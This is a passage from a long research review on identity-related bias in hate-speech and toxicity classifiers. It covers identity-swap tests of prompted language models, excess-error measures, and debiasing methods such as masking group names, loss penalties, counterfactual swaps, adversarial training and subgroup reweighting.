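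Swearing has a similar effect. *Profanity as a cue* (Ye, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested Perspective, Llama Guard 3 and several general-purpose language models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Adding an untargeted swear word to the end of a harmless HateCheck sentence sharply reduced accuracy for most of the models. Masking the swear word in a harmless sentence that already had one raised accuracy, often to nearly 100%. Llama Guard 3 was the least affected, perhaps because it was trained specifically for moderation.

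In Ye and colleagues' tests, larger models lost more accuracy than smaller ones when a swear word appeared in a harmless sentence. *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested a different cue by adding markers of the speaker's ethnicity to a text. The markers reversed some verdicts, more often for some ethnicities than others, but here larger models were more consistent than smaller ones. A group's name can therefore affect a verdict even when it describes the speaker rather than the target.

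### One sentence, seven groups, four language models

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* applies identity swaps to prompted classifiers. It uses the 421 HateCheck templates that exist in identical form for all seven groups, 325 hateful and 96 harmless, for a total of 2,947 sentences. On 24 and 25 September 2026, the researchers tested four models: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. They asked each model for a label, a confidence score and a brief reason.

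Their main measure is the within-template excess error. It compares a classifier's errors on one group with its errors on the same sentences about the other six:

Δ(*g*) = (1 / |*T*|) × Σₜ [ *e*(*t*, *g*) − (1 / (|*G*| − 1)) × Σₕ *e*(*t*, *h*) ]

Here *T* is the set of templates and *G* the set of seven groups. The error *e*(*t*, *g*) is 1 if the classifier gets template *t* wrong for group *g*, and 0 otherwise. The inner sum runs over every group *h* other than *g*. The researchers calculate the measure separately for hateful templates, where every error is a false negative, and for harmless ones, where every error is a false positive.

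Suppose we test a classifier on ten hateful templates, filling in each one with the names of seven groups in turn. It misses three when they name women, one when they name immigrants, and none when they name the other five groups. The error rate for women is 30% and the average for the other six groups is about 1.7%, so the excess for women is the difference, 28.3 percentage points. For immigrants the excess is 10% − 5% = 5 points, and for each of the other five groups it is −6.7 points. The seven excesses always add up to zero. They show how unevenly a classifier errs, not how often, so a classifier that missed every attack would have an excess of zero for each group.

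Many researchers instead score pairs of sentences and report how often a model gets both right. This adds little, because on pairs from HateCheck and from a collection of edited film reviews, the share of pairs with two correct answers was always within 0.008 of the product of the two separate accuracies.

The excess false negatives for women were:

| Model | Balanced accuracy on HateCheck | Excess misses for women, in points | 95% interval |
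|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 | 0.959 | 8.3 | 5.4 to 11.2 |
| DeepSeek | 0.966 | 4.4 | 2.3 to 6.6 |
| GLM | 0.965 | 1.6 | 0.4 to 3.1 |
| MiniMax | 0.953 | 0.6 | −0.1 to 1.5 |

Hy4 missed roughly 10% of the hateful statements about women and about 1% of the same statements about other groups. Its miss rate for attacks on immigrants was 2.9 percentage points above average. For every other combination of model and group, the intervals included zero.

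Balanced accuracy doesn't reveal this gap. DeepSeek had the highest accuracy of the four models and the second-largest gap, while MiniMax had the lowest accuracy and the smallest gap. Women are one of seven groups in the test, so even a large gap barely affects the overall score. Changing the confidence threshold wouldn't close the gap, because the models were at least as confident in their errors about women as in their errors about other groups.

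Hy4's misses included blunt statements such as "Women are just so sickening." But nine of its 32 misses were sentences with altered spelling, and Hy4 tended to miss a sentence and its misspelt version together. The researchers calculated the intervals as if the templates were independent, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than the table shows. A gap of 8.3 points would very likely still be statistically significant with wider intervals.

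### The reasons the models gave

The researchers then compared the reasons the models gave for different verdicts on the same template. Hy4 described "I have so much disdain for these [GROUP]" as "strong personal dislike" and not hateful when the group was women. When the group was trans people, it described the sentence as disdain for them "as a group" and therefore as hate speech.

To count such cases, the researchers searched the models' reasons for two patterns. The first was any phrase that denied the statement targeted a protected group, or that described it as personal or aimed at an individual. The second was any mention of a protected group or characteristic as the grounds for a verdict. They counted a template as a contrast if the reason for the missed attack matched the first pattern and the reason for at least one correct verdict on the same template matched the second. For women,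 Hy4 showed this contrast in 22 of 30 missed templates, DeepSeek in 9 of 16 and GLM in 4 of 6. MiniMax missed only two templates, and neither showed the contrast.

The method itself partly produces this contrast. A model that has answered "not hateful" must give a reason, and denying that the statement targets a group is an obvious one. Pattern matching can also misread a sentence. A model's stated reason may not describe what produced its answer, and the researchers treat the reasons only as stated criteria.

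Some of the models' verdicts may be defensible, because swapping one identity term for another can change more than the group named. "That woman" often just picks out a person, while "that immigrant" draws attention to the person's group. A threat against "that woman" may therefore be less likely to express hatred of women than a threat against "that immigrant" is to express hatred of immigrants.

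But this defence only covers some of the templates, since "Women are just so sickening" can't be about one person. The models also don't apply the distinction consistently. All four flagged "She should be killed", which is harmless under HateCheck's definition because it attacks an individual. Yet GLM passed "I really am just going to murder that woman" on the grounds that it was about an individual. All four models were wrong about the same 26 HateCheck sentences, nearly ten times as many as expected if their errors were independent. Of these, 24 were abuse of individuals or unprotected targets that the models called hate speech. The models evidently flagged abuse of individuals in those cases, so it is odd to treat an individual target as a reason to pass abuse of a woman.

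### Giving the models a definition

A prompted classifier might miss attacks on women because its prompt doesn't say that women are a protected group. The researchers therefore repeated the test with HateCheck's definition in the prompt, which lists sex among the protected characteristics. Hy4's excess for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points, DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, and GLM's from 1.6 to 1.5.

The researchers correctly conclude that the definition did not eliminate the gap, since the gaps for Hy4 and DeepSeek were still clearly above zero. But the test was too small to show that the definition had no effect. DeepSeek's misses fell from 16 templates to 9, and the interval for the change in its excess runs from a drop of 4.1 points to a rise of 0.5.

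The definition's clearest effect was harmful. It lists national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, and Hy4's excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Hy4 now missed 13 attacks that it had caught before, and the reason given in its output was that the definition did not list immigrants. In a sense Hy4 was following its instructions, and the fault lies in the definition, which doesn't quite match the test's labels. Any moderation policy written as a prompt carries the same risk, because a list of protected groups can remove protection from a group it omits and still not fully protect a group it names.

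### False positives that come from the test itself

GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. These rates aren't directly comparable, because HateCheck doesn't include the same harmless sentences for every group. Of its 553 templates that name a group, 132 exist only for some groups, and 81 of those contain reclaimed slurs. Eight of GLM's 13 false positives about Black people were sentences of this kind.

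When the researchers compared only identical templates, GLM's false-positive rate was 3.6 points higher for Black people, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8. For most other models and groups, the differences nearly disappeared. Most of the apparent bias therefore came from the make-up of the test rather than the group's name. But with only 96 harmless templates, a single error changes a group's rate by about one point, so the test could easily have missed a small bias.

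A moderation system that removes posts containing reclaimed slurs silences the group members who use them, whether or not it reacts to the group's ordinary name. Some models also still wrongly flag replies to hate, although these errors don't depend on the group. MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of 173 sentences that quoted hate in order to condemn it, which is still far better than the 2020 BERT classifier's result.

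All of these results come from testing four models by Chinese companies on short, artificial English sentences. The researchers did not test models from American companies and tried only one wording of the definition.

### Recognising dehumanisation

HateCheck tests only whether models can recognise hateful sentences. Deciding whether a sentence dehumanises anyone is harder, and language models tend to apply that label too widely. *Beyond Hate Speech* (Saffari, Shafiei and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 906 dehumanising posts from a dataset whose annotators had also recorded the type of hate and its target. A later revision tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 mini, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The newest dates from April 2025, so current models may well do better.

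The easier task was to separate the 906 posts from an equal number of randomly chosen posts, about half of which were harmless. Claude did best, with an accuracy of 84.6%. The harder task was to separate them from 906 posts containing other kinds of hate, mostly insults. Claude got 54% right, barely better than guessing, when the prompt only told it to find the targets and decide whether the author dehumanised them. Its accuracy rose to 78% when the prompt included five examples and let it choose between "blatant", "subtle" and "none", with only "blatant" counting as dehumanisation. With a different set of five examples, accuracy was 71%. When "subtle" counted too, accuracy fell to about 54%, because Claude found at least subtle dehumanisation in nearly every hateful post.

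In its best set-up, Claude wrongly labelled 318 of the 906 other hateful posts as dehumanising, including 43% of the insults. Its accuracy implies it missed only about 73 of the dehumanising ones. Mistral wrongly labelled 667 and missed about 97. Threats and loaded words such as "illegals" often triggered a false label. The dehumanising posts the models missed tended to imply a comparison without stating it, as in a joke that asks whether a dog or a [GROUP] is smarter.

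Every post in the harder task was hateful, so these false positives are insults mislabelled as dehumanising, not harmless texts like the false positives discussed so far. This mistake would matter to a researcher who wanted to track dehumanising language before an outbreak of violence, or to a platform that penalises such language more harshly.

Saffari and colleagues also report that the models' errors differed between groups. Mistral over-predicted dehumanisation most for gay men, Chinese people and trans people. Claude also over-predicted it for some of these groups, but less often. Mistral was more likely to miss dehumanisation of refugees and South Asians, and Claude was more likely to miss it for lesbians and immigrants.

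This is weaker evidence about names than an identity swap, because the posts about each group were different. The researchers also divided each group's errors by all the posts about that group, so a group with few dehumanising posts would have a low miss rate even if the model missed all of them. They tested whether each error rate was above zero, which is true of any classifier that makes mistakes, but not whether the rates differed from each other. Some groups were also small, with only 45 posts about South Asians in the harder task and even fewer about Chinese people. The general tendency to over-predict is well supported, but the ranking of groups is not.

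### Commercial moderation services

Platforms often buy moderation from a company instead of building their own classifier. Hartmann and colleagues audited Perspective and the moderation services of Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft. OpenAI's and Amazon's did slightly better than the rest, but all five missed much of the implied hate, especially against LGBTQ people. The services also over-flagged harmless content about LGBTQ, Black, Jewish and Muslim people.

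Both kinds of error therefore affected LGBTQ people, as one would expect if the services relied on group names. Only two of the five services disclosed the date of their model, 2023 in both cases, so the results may not describe what the companies sell today.

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared how far seven moderation systems agree with each other: Perspective, the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, and the general-purpose models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. The test sentences combined "all" or "some" with a group and a hateful phrase, and some also called for exclusion or harm. The systems often disagreed about the same sentence, so whether a post stays up can depend on which one a platform uses.

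The systems agreed more about groups defined by race, gender or sexual orientation than about groups defined by class, education or personal interests, according to *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*, a summary by the researchers' own institution, the Annenberg School for Communication. Part of this gap must come from differences in what counts as hate speech. Most definitions don't cover attacks on people for their education or hobbies, so a system that doesn't flag such an attack may be applying its definition correctly.

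Differences within a single system are harder to excuse. PsyPost's *AI hate speech detectors show major inconsistencies new study reveals* reports an analysis in which several of the language models had different thresholds for calling a statement hateful, depending on the group. These models flagged almost any negative statement about one group, but flagged statements about another only when they were much more aggressive.

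### Which error now dominates, and for whom

Among the errors prompted language models make, missed attacks on women now depend most clearly on the group's name. Three of the four models tested in September 2026 showed this error on sentences that were identical apart from the name. The BERT classifiers of 2020 also had relatively low recall for women, as did all five classifiers in Jin and colleagues' study. Immigrants come next, though the evidence is less consistent. Hy4 missed more attacks on them than on most groups, and the larger Llama Guard model had its lowest recall for them, but DeepSeek, GLM and MiniMax showed no clear gap.

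False positives on neutral mentions of a group have become much rarer in these models. Those that remain mainly affect Black people, and many involve reclaimed slurs. People who depend on older fine-tuned classifiers or the commercial services of 2024 still have reason to worry about both errors. Among harmless posts, those about Black, gay, Muslim and Jewish people are the most likely to be removed by these older systems.

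In fine-tuned classifiers, the two errors probably have the same cause. People often mention women in ordinary conversation, so a smaller share of those mentions is hateful, and the word "women" gains less weight in training than "Muslims" or "gay". The low weight makes classifiers less likely to flag harmless sentences about women, but it also lowers the scores of attacks on them. This explanation doesn't apply as easily to prompted models, which don't base their verdicts on a comparable set of labelled posts. The reasons they give suggest a narrower idea of what counts as hatred of women, but nobody has yet traced where in their training that idea comes from.

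## What happens when group names are hidden, penalised or balanced out in training?

Adding harmless examples, as Dixon and colleagues did, weakens the shortcut, but a single common group name can need thousands of new texts. Most later remedies keep the existing posts and change what a fine-tuned classifier can learn from them. Developers have hidden group names, penalised the classifier for relying on them, added copies of posts with the group swapped, and given more weight to the kinds of post on which the classifier does worst.

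With any of these remedies, a classifier may stop flagging friendly remarks about a group but also stop recognising attacks on it, because the group's name is necessary evidence of an attack. Many of the remedies also depend on a list of names prepared in advance, which always leaves some groups out.

### Deleting or masking the names

The simplest approach is to delete every listed name. Kennedy and colleagues tried this with their 25 identity words in both training and test posts. "[GROUP] are parasites" then becomes "are parasites", which no longer shows that the target was a protected group.

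Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, worked out more carefully which words to hide. They call any word that strongly predicts the hateful label an artifact, and separate authentic artifacts from spurious ones. Authentic artifacts, such as slurs and "filthy", can express hate or contempt themselves, so a classifier should keep using them. Spurious artifacts predict the label only because of whom people attack online or how researchers collected the data. They include ordinary group names such as "muslim" and "women", as well as words like "people" and "RT", the old Twitter abbreviation for a repost.

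They built their list in four steps:

1. They took posts from Reddit, Twitter, Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront, choosing datasets whose creators had tried to avoid keyword searches.
2. For each word *t* they calculated its pointwise mutual information with the hateful class *c*, which is log [*p*(*t*, *c*) / (*p*(*t*) *p*(*c*))]. In the earlier example, where 120 of the 200 posts with the name are hateful, the fraction in brackets is 12. The name and hate occur together twelve times as often as they would by chance.
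3. They rescaled the scores and averaged them over the four platforms, so that words like "RT", which predict hate on only some sites, moved down the ranking.
4. Two annotators sorted the top 200 words into authentic and spurious, and into names and other words. Their agreement was 0.69 at first and 0.83 after they had discussed the difficult cases.

Ramponi and Tonelli then hid the spurious names in the training posts, either by deleting them or by replacing them all with one placeholder, and compared the two methods. The test posts kept their names in both cases. With the placeholder, the network is meant to learn to associate hate with a word that never occurs in a test post, so the association can't distort its predictions there. After deletion, the network may associate hate with neighbouring words instead.

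They trained BERT on each platform and tested it on all four. The table shows averages over the twelve pairings in which the training and test platforms differ. F1 is the mean of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless posts.

| Names in the training posts | F1 | Harmless posts with a listed name that BERT flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Left in | 64.0 | 23.6% |
| Deleted | 62.6 | 17.2% |
| Masked | 62.0 | 11.8% |

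Masking halved false positives on average and lowered them in all 16 pairings, including those that used the same platform for training and testing. It also lowered F1 in 14 of the 16, with the largest drop, from 69.6 to 63.5, for a classifier trained on Reddit and tested on Stormfront. F1 fell despite fewer false positives, so the classifiers were probably missing more hate. Masking the other spurious words, such as "people", gave mixed results.

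A name is masked only if it strongly predicts hate in the training data. The name of a group that the data rarely mention will therefore stay visible, but the classifier will also have learned less of a shortcut for it. Masking doesn't help the classifier recognise attacks on such a group. Reclaimed slurs count as authentic artifacts, so they aren't masked, and masking doesn't help the group members who use them.

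Hiding more words can make a classifier worse at detecting toxic comments. Schäfer and colleagues automated the method by hiding every word strongly associated with any of 24 identities in CivilComments. This removed 751 different words, including "world", "religious" and "europe", and F1 for toxic comments fell from 0.64 to 0.55. They left out Ramponi and Tonelli's manual sorting, so the result is better evidence about careless lists than about the original method.

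### Penalising the name's contribution

Kennedy and colleagues' own remedy leaves the names in the posts. During training it adds a cost whenever a name by itself moves the classifier's score:

*L* = *L′* + α × Σ φ(*w*)²

*L′* is the ordinary classification loss, φ(*w*) is the importance of the name *w*, and the sum runs over the listed names in the post. The number α sets how much the penalty counts. With α at 0.1, a name with an importance of 3 adds 0.9 to the loss, and one with an importance of 1 adds 0.1.

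They estimate importance with a procedure called sampling and occlusion:

1. A language model replaces the words on either side of the name with other plausible words.
2. The classifier scores the result. The score is its number for "hate" minus its number for "not hate".
3. The program blanks out the name and the classifier scores the text again.
4. The program subtracts the new score from the old one, repeats the procedure with other sampled words, and averages the differences.

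In symbols, φ(*w*) = E[*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *w*)], where E is the average over the sampled words. Because the neighbouring words vary, this average measures what the name contributes regardless of its particular context. A network can keep the average near zero and still let the name affect the score when it appears beside "vermin". In Balkır and colleagues' terms, the penalty can lower a name's sufficiency while leaving it necessary.

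To measure false positives, Kennedy and colleagues collected 12,500 New York Times texts that contain the listed names, and assumed that all were harmless apart from quotations. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over ten training runs on Gab posts.

| | F1 on Gab | Recall on Gab | Accuracy on harmless news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 67.9 ± 3.1 | 66.8 ± 7.0 | 77.8 ± 4.8 |
| Names deleted | 63.4 ± 3.1 | 60.1 ± 6.6 | 89.8 ± 3.8 |
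| Penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5 ± 1.3 | 69.0 ± 3.0 | 83.2 ± 5.0 |
| Penalty, α = 1.0 | 66.7 ± 2.5 | 69.4 ± 3.8 | 90.1 ± 2.6 |

The news test measures only false positives, so it has to be read together with the results on Gab.

Many of the spreads overlap. The rise in F1 from 67.9 to 69.5 could easily be chance, although the improvement on news texts at the same setting is probably real. The best evidence for the penalty comes from comparing the stronger penalty with deletion. Both got about 90% of the news texts right, but the classifier with the stronger penalty caught roughly 35 more of the 372 hateful test posts.

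There was less room for improvement when the models were trained on Stormfront posts. Plain BERT already classified 92.3% of the news texts correctly, and the stronger penalty raised this to 95.4% with almost no change in F1.

Kennedy and colleagues also tried a version that needs less computation, which blanks out the group name in the original post without resampling the words around it. It did almost as well on news texts (89.4%), but precision on Gab fell from 69.9% to 60.6%. One likely reason is that this version penalises the name even in "I hate [GROUP]", where it ought to matter.

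Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated the experiments, starting from the original code. On Gab, their scores were mostly lower, but the pattern was similar. Plain BERT had an F1 of 60.1 and classified 70.5% of the news texts correctly. Deletion gave 57.8 and 84.4%, and the weaker penalty gave 64.2 and 74.6%. They say they could not confirm the gain in recall over deletion, even though their own figures show recall of 66% with the penalty and 56% with deletion. They report no Gab result for the stronger penalty, so the most favourable comparison has not been repeated.

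Their Stormfront results are less encouraging, with the stronger penalty giving 90.9% on news texts, slightly below plain BERT's 91.9%. On a new Twitter dataset, the penalty raised F1 from 51.6 to 66.4, a far larger gain than on either original dataset, which they don't explain. The penalty also slows training. In the original experiments, one pass through the training data took 19 minutes instead of 5.

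The penalty that Kennedy and colleagues applied changed which words the classifier relied on. The word "muslim" dropped 1,855 places in the ranking of words by importance, while "infection", "poisoned" and "rotting", which can all be used in dehumanising comparisons, rose into the top twenty. But "stayed" and "ought" did too, so the classifier may have replaced some accidental associations with others. It also still failed on posts that require reasoning across sentences, such as one in which the writer reports Donald Trump's insult to Haiti, El Salvador and Africa and adds that he was telling the truth.

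The penalty applies only to the 25 names on the list, which include "gay", "women" and "mexican" but not "immigrants" or "disabled". The classifier can still rely on names outside the list.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Take its Essence, Discard its Dross!*, object that most such methods suppress a word's useful effect along with its misleading one. In the Twitter dataset they use, 76% of tweets containing "black" are toxic, so the word carries some information. Their method corrects the score when the classifier is used. It trains three small classifiers on top of a shared network, one for the whole sentence, one for the listed words alone, and one for the listed words combined with their context. For each new text, it computes the classifiers' joint score, recomputes it with everything except the listed words held constant, and subtracts the second score from the first. This leaves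 the evidence from the sentence and from the words in context.

Lu and colleagues report that their method is more accurate and fairer than the competing methods. But the subtraction still needs a list, and they take theirs from *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021), which has only 26 patterns for ordinary names.

### Training on identity swaps

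Developers can also use identity swaps for training as well as testing. They copy each post that names a group, put other groups' names into the copies, and keep the original label. Each name then appears in the same sentences with the same labels, so no name predicts the label better than another.

Swapping group names makes the classifier treat them alike, but it may still use them as shortcuts. In the earlier example, 60% of the 200 posts with the name are hateful. If those posts were copied with every other group's name swapped in, 60% of the copies would be hateful too, and the classifier would give all the names much the same weight. Swapping could even create a shortcut for a group that didn't have one.

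A more familiar objection is that a hateful sentence does not always keep its label when the group changes. "All [GROUP] should go back to their country" is a common attack on Moroccans in the Netherlands, but would be a strange thing to say there about Germans. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to justify a filter. A language model estimates each sentence's probability, and the filter keeps a copy with a different group name only if it is at least as probable as the original. It should therefore keep the version about Turks and drop the one about Germans.

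Researchers took 2,649 Dutch posts containing one of 85 group terms and used four methods to make copies with the term swapped for another. One method used a probability filter, and another used a dictionary that replaced a term only with others of the same category and part of speech. The other two used a large language model, which either chose replacements freely or took them from a fixed list. All four methods produced some nonsense. The Dutch idiom for discrediting someone literally means "to make someone black", and the model working from the list changed "black" to "white". It also wrote about people coming out "as old". The probability filter let through ungrammatical sentences and produced 49,104 copies, more than any other method, so it evidently excluded less than intended.

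Bauer and colleagues trained a Dutch version of BERT further on each set of copies. Accuracy on real posts rose from 75% to between 77% and 79%, perhaps partly because the model had more training data. They then inserted the 85 terms into 17 harmless and 17 toxic templates, such as "hug [GROUP]" and "destroy [GROUP]". They measured how much the verdict changed with the term, with zero meaning that it never changed.

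| Training data | Harmless templates | Toxic templates |
|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Swaps with the probability filter | 0.001 | 0.20 |
| Swaps from the dictionary | 0.003 | 0.28 |
| Swaps by a language model, free choice | 0.011 | 0.26 |
| Swaps by a language model, fixed list | 0.001 | 0.32 |

Every set of swaps made the classifier almost perfectly consistent on harmless text but less consistent on toxic text. Bauer and colleagues suspect that unrealistic copies added noise. Their other results suggest that the retrained classifiers had also become more reluctant to flag anything. On real posts, recall for the "offensive" class fell from 91% to about 80%, while recall for the "appropriate" class rose from 72% to between 81% and 84%. A cautious classifier passes nearly all harmless sentences, whichever group they name, but flags a toxic sentence only if something else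 in it, which may be the group name, raises the score enough.

Swaps based on dictionaries or lists cover only the groups someone has listed. A language model that chooses its own swaps can go beyond those lists. In this study, the model replaced Dutch personal names with Arabic-sounding ones, and a football club's colours with terms for levels of education.

### Training the network to forget the group

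Adversarial training tries to remove information about the target from the network's internal representation of a text. Schäfer and colleagues put two kinds of classifier on top of the same BERT encoder, the part of the network that turns a comment into numbers. One predicts toxicity. The others, the adversaries, try to work out from the same numbers which group the comment mentions. In simplified form, each training step changes the encoder's parameters θ as follows:

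θ := θ − η (∂*J*_tox/∂θ − λ ∂*J*_id/∂θ)

*J*_tox and *J*_id are the losses for predicting toxicity and identity, η is the step size, and λ sets the strength of the correction. The minus sign in front of λ reverses the identity loss's usual effect on the encoder, so the encoder is trained to help predict toxicity while making the group harder to identify. The identity classifiers train normally, learning to use any traces of the group that remain.

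Removing every trace of a target would discard evidence the classifier needs, so Schäfer and colleagues distinguished three levels of information: whether a comment mentions any group, which category the group belongs to (such as religion), and which group it is. Their fullest version trains the encoder to keep the first level and discard the other two.

This version detected toxicity as well as the uncorrected classifier, with an F1 of 0.64 for both, but it's doubtful how much identity information it removed. An identity classifier reading the uncorrected encoder had an average F1 of only 0.07 over 24 identities, compared with 0.08 for the corrected encoder. Schäfer and colleagues compare the 0.08 with 0.10, the result when the encoder was trained to detect mentions but not to remove any information. The score is slightly lower than that baseline, but no lower than with ordinary training.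 A simpler version, with an adversary only for the specific group, reduced the score to 0.05.

Adversarial training needs no list of words, but someone has to label the training comments by identity. To test whether it helps with groups missing from those comments, Schäfer and colleagues removed all comments about religious groups from the training data and tested on 7,514 comments about them. The uncorrected classifier had an F1 of 0.57, and the versions trained to discard information about specific groups scored 0.58 or 0.59 but lost 0.01 to 0.03 on comments about other subjects. The gain of 0.01 or 0.02 could be chance, because they trained each version only once, and Kennedy and colleagues' F1 scores varied by about 0.03 between runs of the same BERT classifier.

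### Balancing the subgroups

Developers can also change how much each kind of post counts in training, rather than changing the text or the representation. They divide the data into subgroups by identity and label, such as toxic comments that mention Muslims and harmless comments that do. The standard version of CivilComments for this purpose has eight identities (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White), which gives 16 subgroups. Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any subgroup.

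Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains the network to minimise the loss on the worst-performing subgroup instead of the average loss. Deep feature reweighting takes less compute. Developers train the network in the ordinary way, then retrain only the last layer on equal numbers of examples from each subgroup.

The earlier example shows why equal numbers help. Its smallest subgroup is the 80 harmless posts that contain the name. Taking 80 posts from each of the four subgroups makes the odds of hate 1 both with and without the name, so the name's weight becomes ln 1 − ln 1 = 0. But this leaves only 320 of the 10,000 posts, which is enough to retrain one layer but far too few to train a whole network.

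Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, compare several methods on CivilComments:

| Method | Uses identity labels | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 57.1% | 92.3% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 69.9% | 88.9% |
| Deep feature reweighting | Yes | 70.1% | 87.2% |
| Just train twice | No | 69.3% | 91.1% |
| Li and colleagues' method | No | 79.5% | 87.2% |

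A classifier with an average accuracy of 92% can still get barely more than half the comments right in one subgroup. Balancing raises accuracy in that subgroup by about 13 percentage points but lowers average accuracy by 3 to 5 points. "Just train twice" gives extra weight to the examples that a first round of training got wrong, and it does nearly as well without identity labels.

These gains in worst-group accuracy mainly mean that the classifier misses fewer toxic comments, not that it produces fewer false positives. This is because the worst subgroup under ordinary training, according to Ravuru and Srivastava, is toxic comments that mention Christians, of which their BERT classifier missed about four in ten. If the classifier catches more toxic comments and average accuracy still falls, it must be mislabelling more harmless ones.

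A group without an identity label is not treated as a subgroup in training or in calculating worst-group accuracy. The eight labelled identities do not include immigrants or disabled people, so a classifier could get much worse for both without any change in that score.

### Finding shortcuts without a list

Li and colleagues' method needs neither group names nor identity labels. It assumes that a strong shortcut shows up in the network's internal representation. The method computes the average representation of each class, then finds examples that lie closer to the average of the opposite class. A harmless comment that lies among the toxic ones may be there because it names a group. For each class, the method averages the misplaced and well-placed examples, giving the two sets equal weight. It then learns a transformation that moves all examples of the class towards this balanced centre,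 and retrains the final classifier.

Li and colleagues prove that this works in a simplified model with one genuine feature and one shortcut. The shortcut agrees with the label with probability ρ and is *B* times as strong as the genuine feature. The program separates the two groups correctly if (2ρ − 1)²*B*⁴ > 1. A shortcut that agrees with the label 90% of the time has to be only 1.12 times as strong as the genuine feature, but one that agrees 60% of the time has to be more than 2.2 times as strong. They acknowledge that the method may miss weak shortcuts. In principle, it can help a group that nobody thought to list, but it doesn't identify the shortcuts it removes, so a moderator couldn't tell which groups had benefited.

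UNMASK (Ravuru and Srivastava, August 2026) describes shortcuts in a form people can read, because each pattern it tests is a short program, such as a check for any of several religious words. On CivilComments, it narrowed 1,695 candidate patterns to ten. Six of the ten contained identity terms, together covering six of the eight standard identities. A simpler search for the words most closely associated with toxicity found only insults.

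The patterns then defined the subgroups for deep feature reweighting. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa, while BERT's average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. With labels from human annotators, BERT's worst-group accuracy had been 70.1%, so the automatic patterns were an adequate substitute.

The two identities it missed were "male" and "female", which is unfortunate because classifiers miss attacks on women particularly often. One of the ten patterns consists of insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which Ramponi and Tonelli would call authentic artifacts. An insult is a good reason to call a comment toxic, but an automatic search for predictive patterns doesn't reliably separate good reasons from bad ones.

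UNMASK's results also depend on how developers use the patterns it finds. In product of experts, a simple classifier that sees only the shortcuts trains alongside the full network. The full network learns little from examples the simple classifier already gets right, so it has to rely on other evidence. With this method, UNMASK's patterns led to fewer false positives but more false negatives than patterns from simpler searches. Accuracy was higher on harmless comments for all eight identities, by up to 6.1 points, and lower on toxic comments for all eight, by up to 5.9 points. Averaged over the 16 subgroups, accuracy was 77.6%, compared with 77.7% for ordinary training.

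### Why automated debiasing disappointed

Zhou and colleagues ran into similar problems in 2021 with 86,000 tweets, 32,000 of them toxic. They wanted to train a network alongside a simple classifier that saw only ordinary group names, but that classifier reached 63% accuracy, the same as calling every tweet harmless. Only about 4% of the tweets contained such a name. When they gave the simple classifier swear words instead, the full network's accuracy fell from 94.2% to 89.7%, and its false-positive rate on tweets with ordinary group names rose from 10.2% to 14.0%. Discouraging the network from relying on swear words may have made it rely more on group names.

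The researchers also tried filtering the training data. They tracked a classifier's confidence in each tweet's correct label during training, and used this to sort the tweets into easy, hard and ambiguous ones. A classifier could label the easy tweets correctly by using a shortcut, so training on the others should help. Networks trained on the hard third or the ambiguous third kept their overall accuracy and flagged fewer harmless tweets containing group names, but improved little on tweets containing swear words.

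Group names were more closely associated with toxicity in the easy tweets than in the full dataset, yet a network trained on those tweets also made fewer false positives on group names, though with a lower F1. A weaker association in the data therefore doesn't reliably predict a less biased classifier. Filtering also worked poorly across platforms. When Ramponi and Tonelli trained on the ambiguous third of their Twitter data and tested on Gab, false positives on harmless posts with listed names rose from 41.7% to 52.5%.

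Zhou and colleagues found many labelling errors in the test tweets, including some in tweets about attacks on groups that people do not usually think of as targets. A classifier that judges a mislabelled tweet correctly is marked wrong, so some of the measured drop in accuracy from debiasing may be due to the labels.

Correcting the labels worked better in their study. They had GPT-3 translate tweets from African American English into the English more typical of white Americans, and if a classifier labelled the translation harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to harmless. A network trained on the new labels associated the dialect less with toxicity than the debiased networks did. The demonstration was small, used machine-made labels and concerned dialect instead of group names. Each tweet also still had only a single label, which doesn't identify whom the tweet attacks or which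 words make it an attack.

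## What are context-sensitive and transitive labels, and did they stop a model memorising targets?

When a post has a single hate label, a model can learn to associate that label with any name in the post, even that of someone the writer is defending. Holur, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Which side are you on?*, instead label each person, group or thing in a post separately, according to how the writer sees it. Their data concern vaccine conspiracy theories, not hate speech, but the danger is similar because conspiracy theorists repeatedly deride the same people and communities, so a model trained on their posts could simply memorise the names. The researchers argue that a model must learn "the phrases, contexts, and transitivity" by which writers put someone on one side or the other.

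A context-sensitive label describes the role an entity plays in one post, so the same name can have different labels in different posts. An entity gets a transitive label through its stated link to another entity in the same post. For example, a writer's opinion of a vaccine can determine the label of the person developing it.

### Labelling roles instead of posts

Holur and colleagues give a model a post and one noun phrase from it, and the model decides whether the writer treats the phrase as an Insider, an Outsider or neither. Insiders include the writer, anyone the writer identifies with, and things the writer presents as beneficial. Outsiders are people and things the writer opposes, often because they seem to threaten the Insiders. Laws and machines can have either label, but the researchers treat diseases and natural disasters as Outsiders for everyone. The distinction comes from social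 identity theory, which describes how people divide the world into their own group and others. The researchers wrote no formal rules for the distinction and left the model to learn it from labelled examples.

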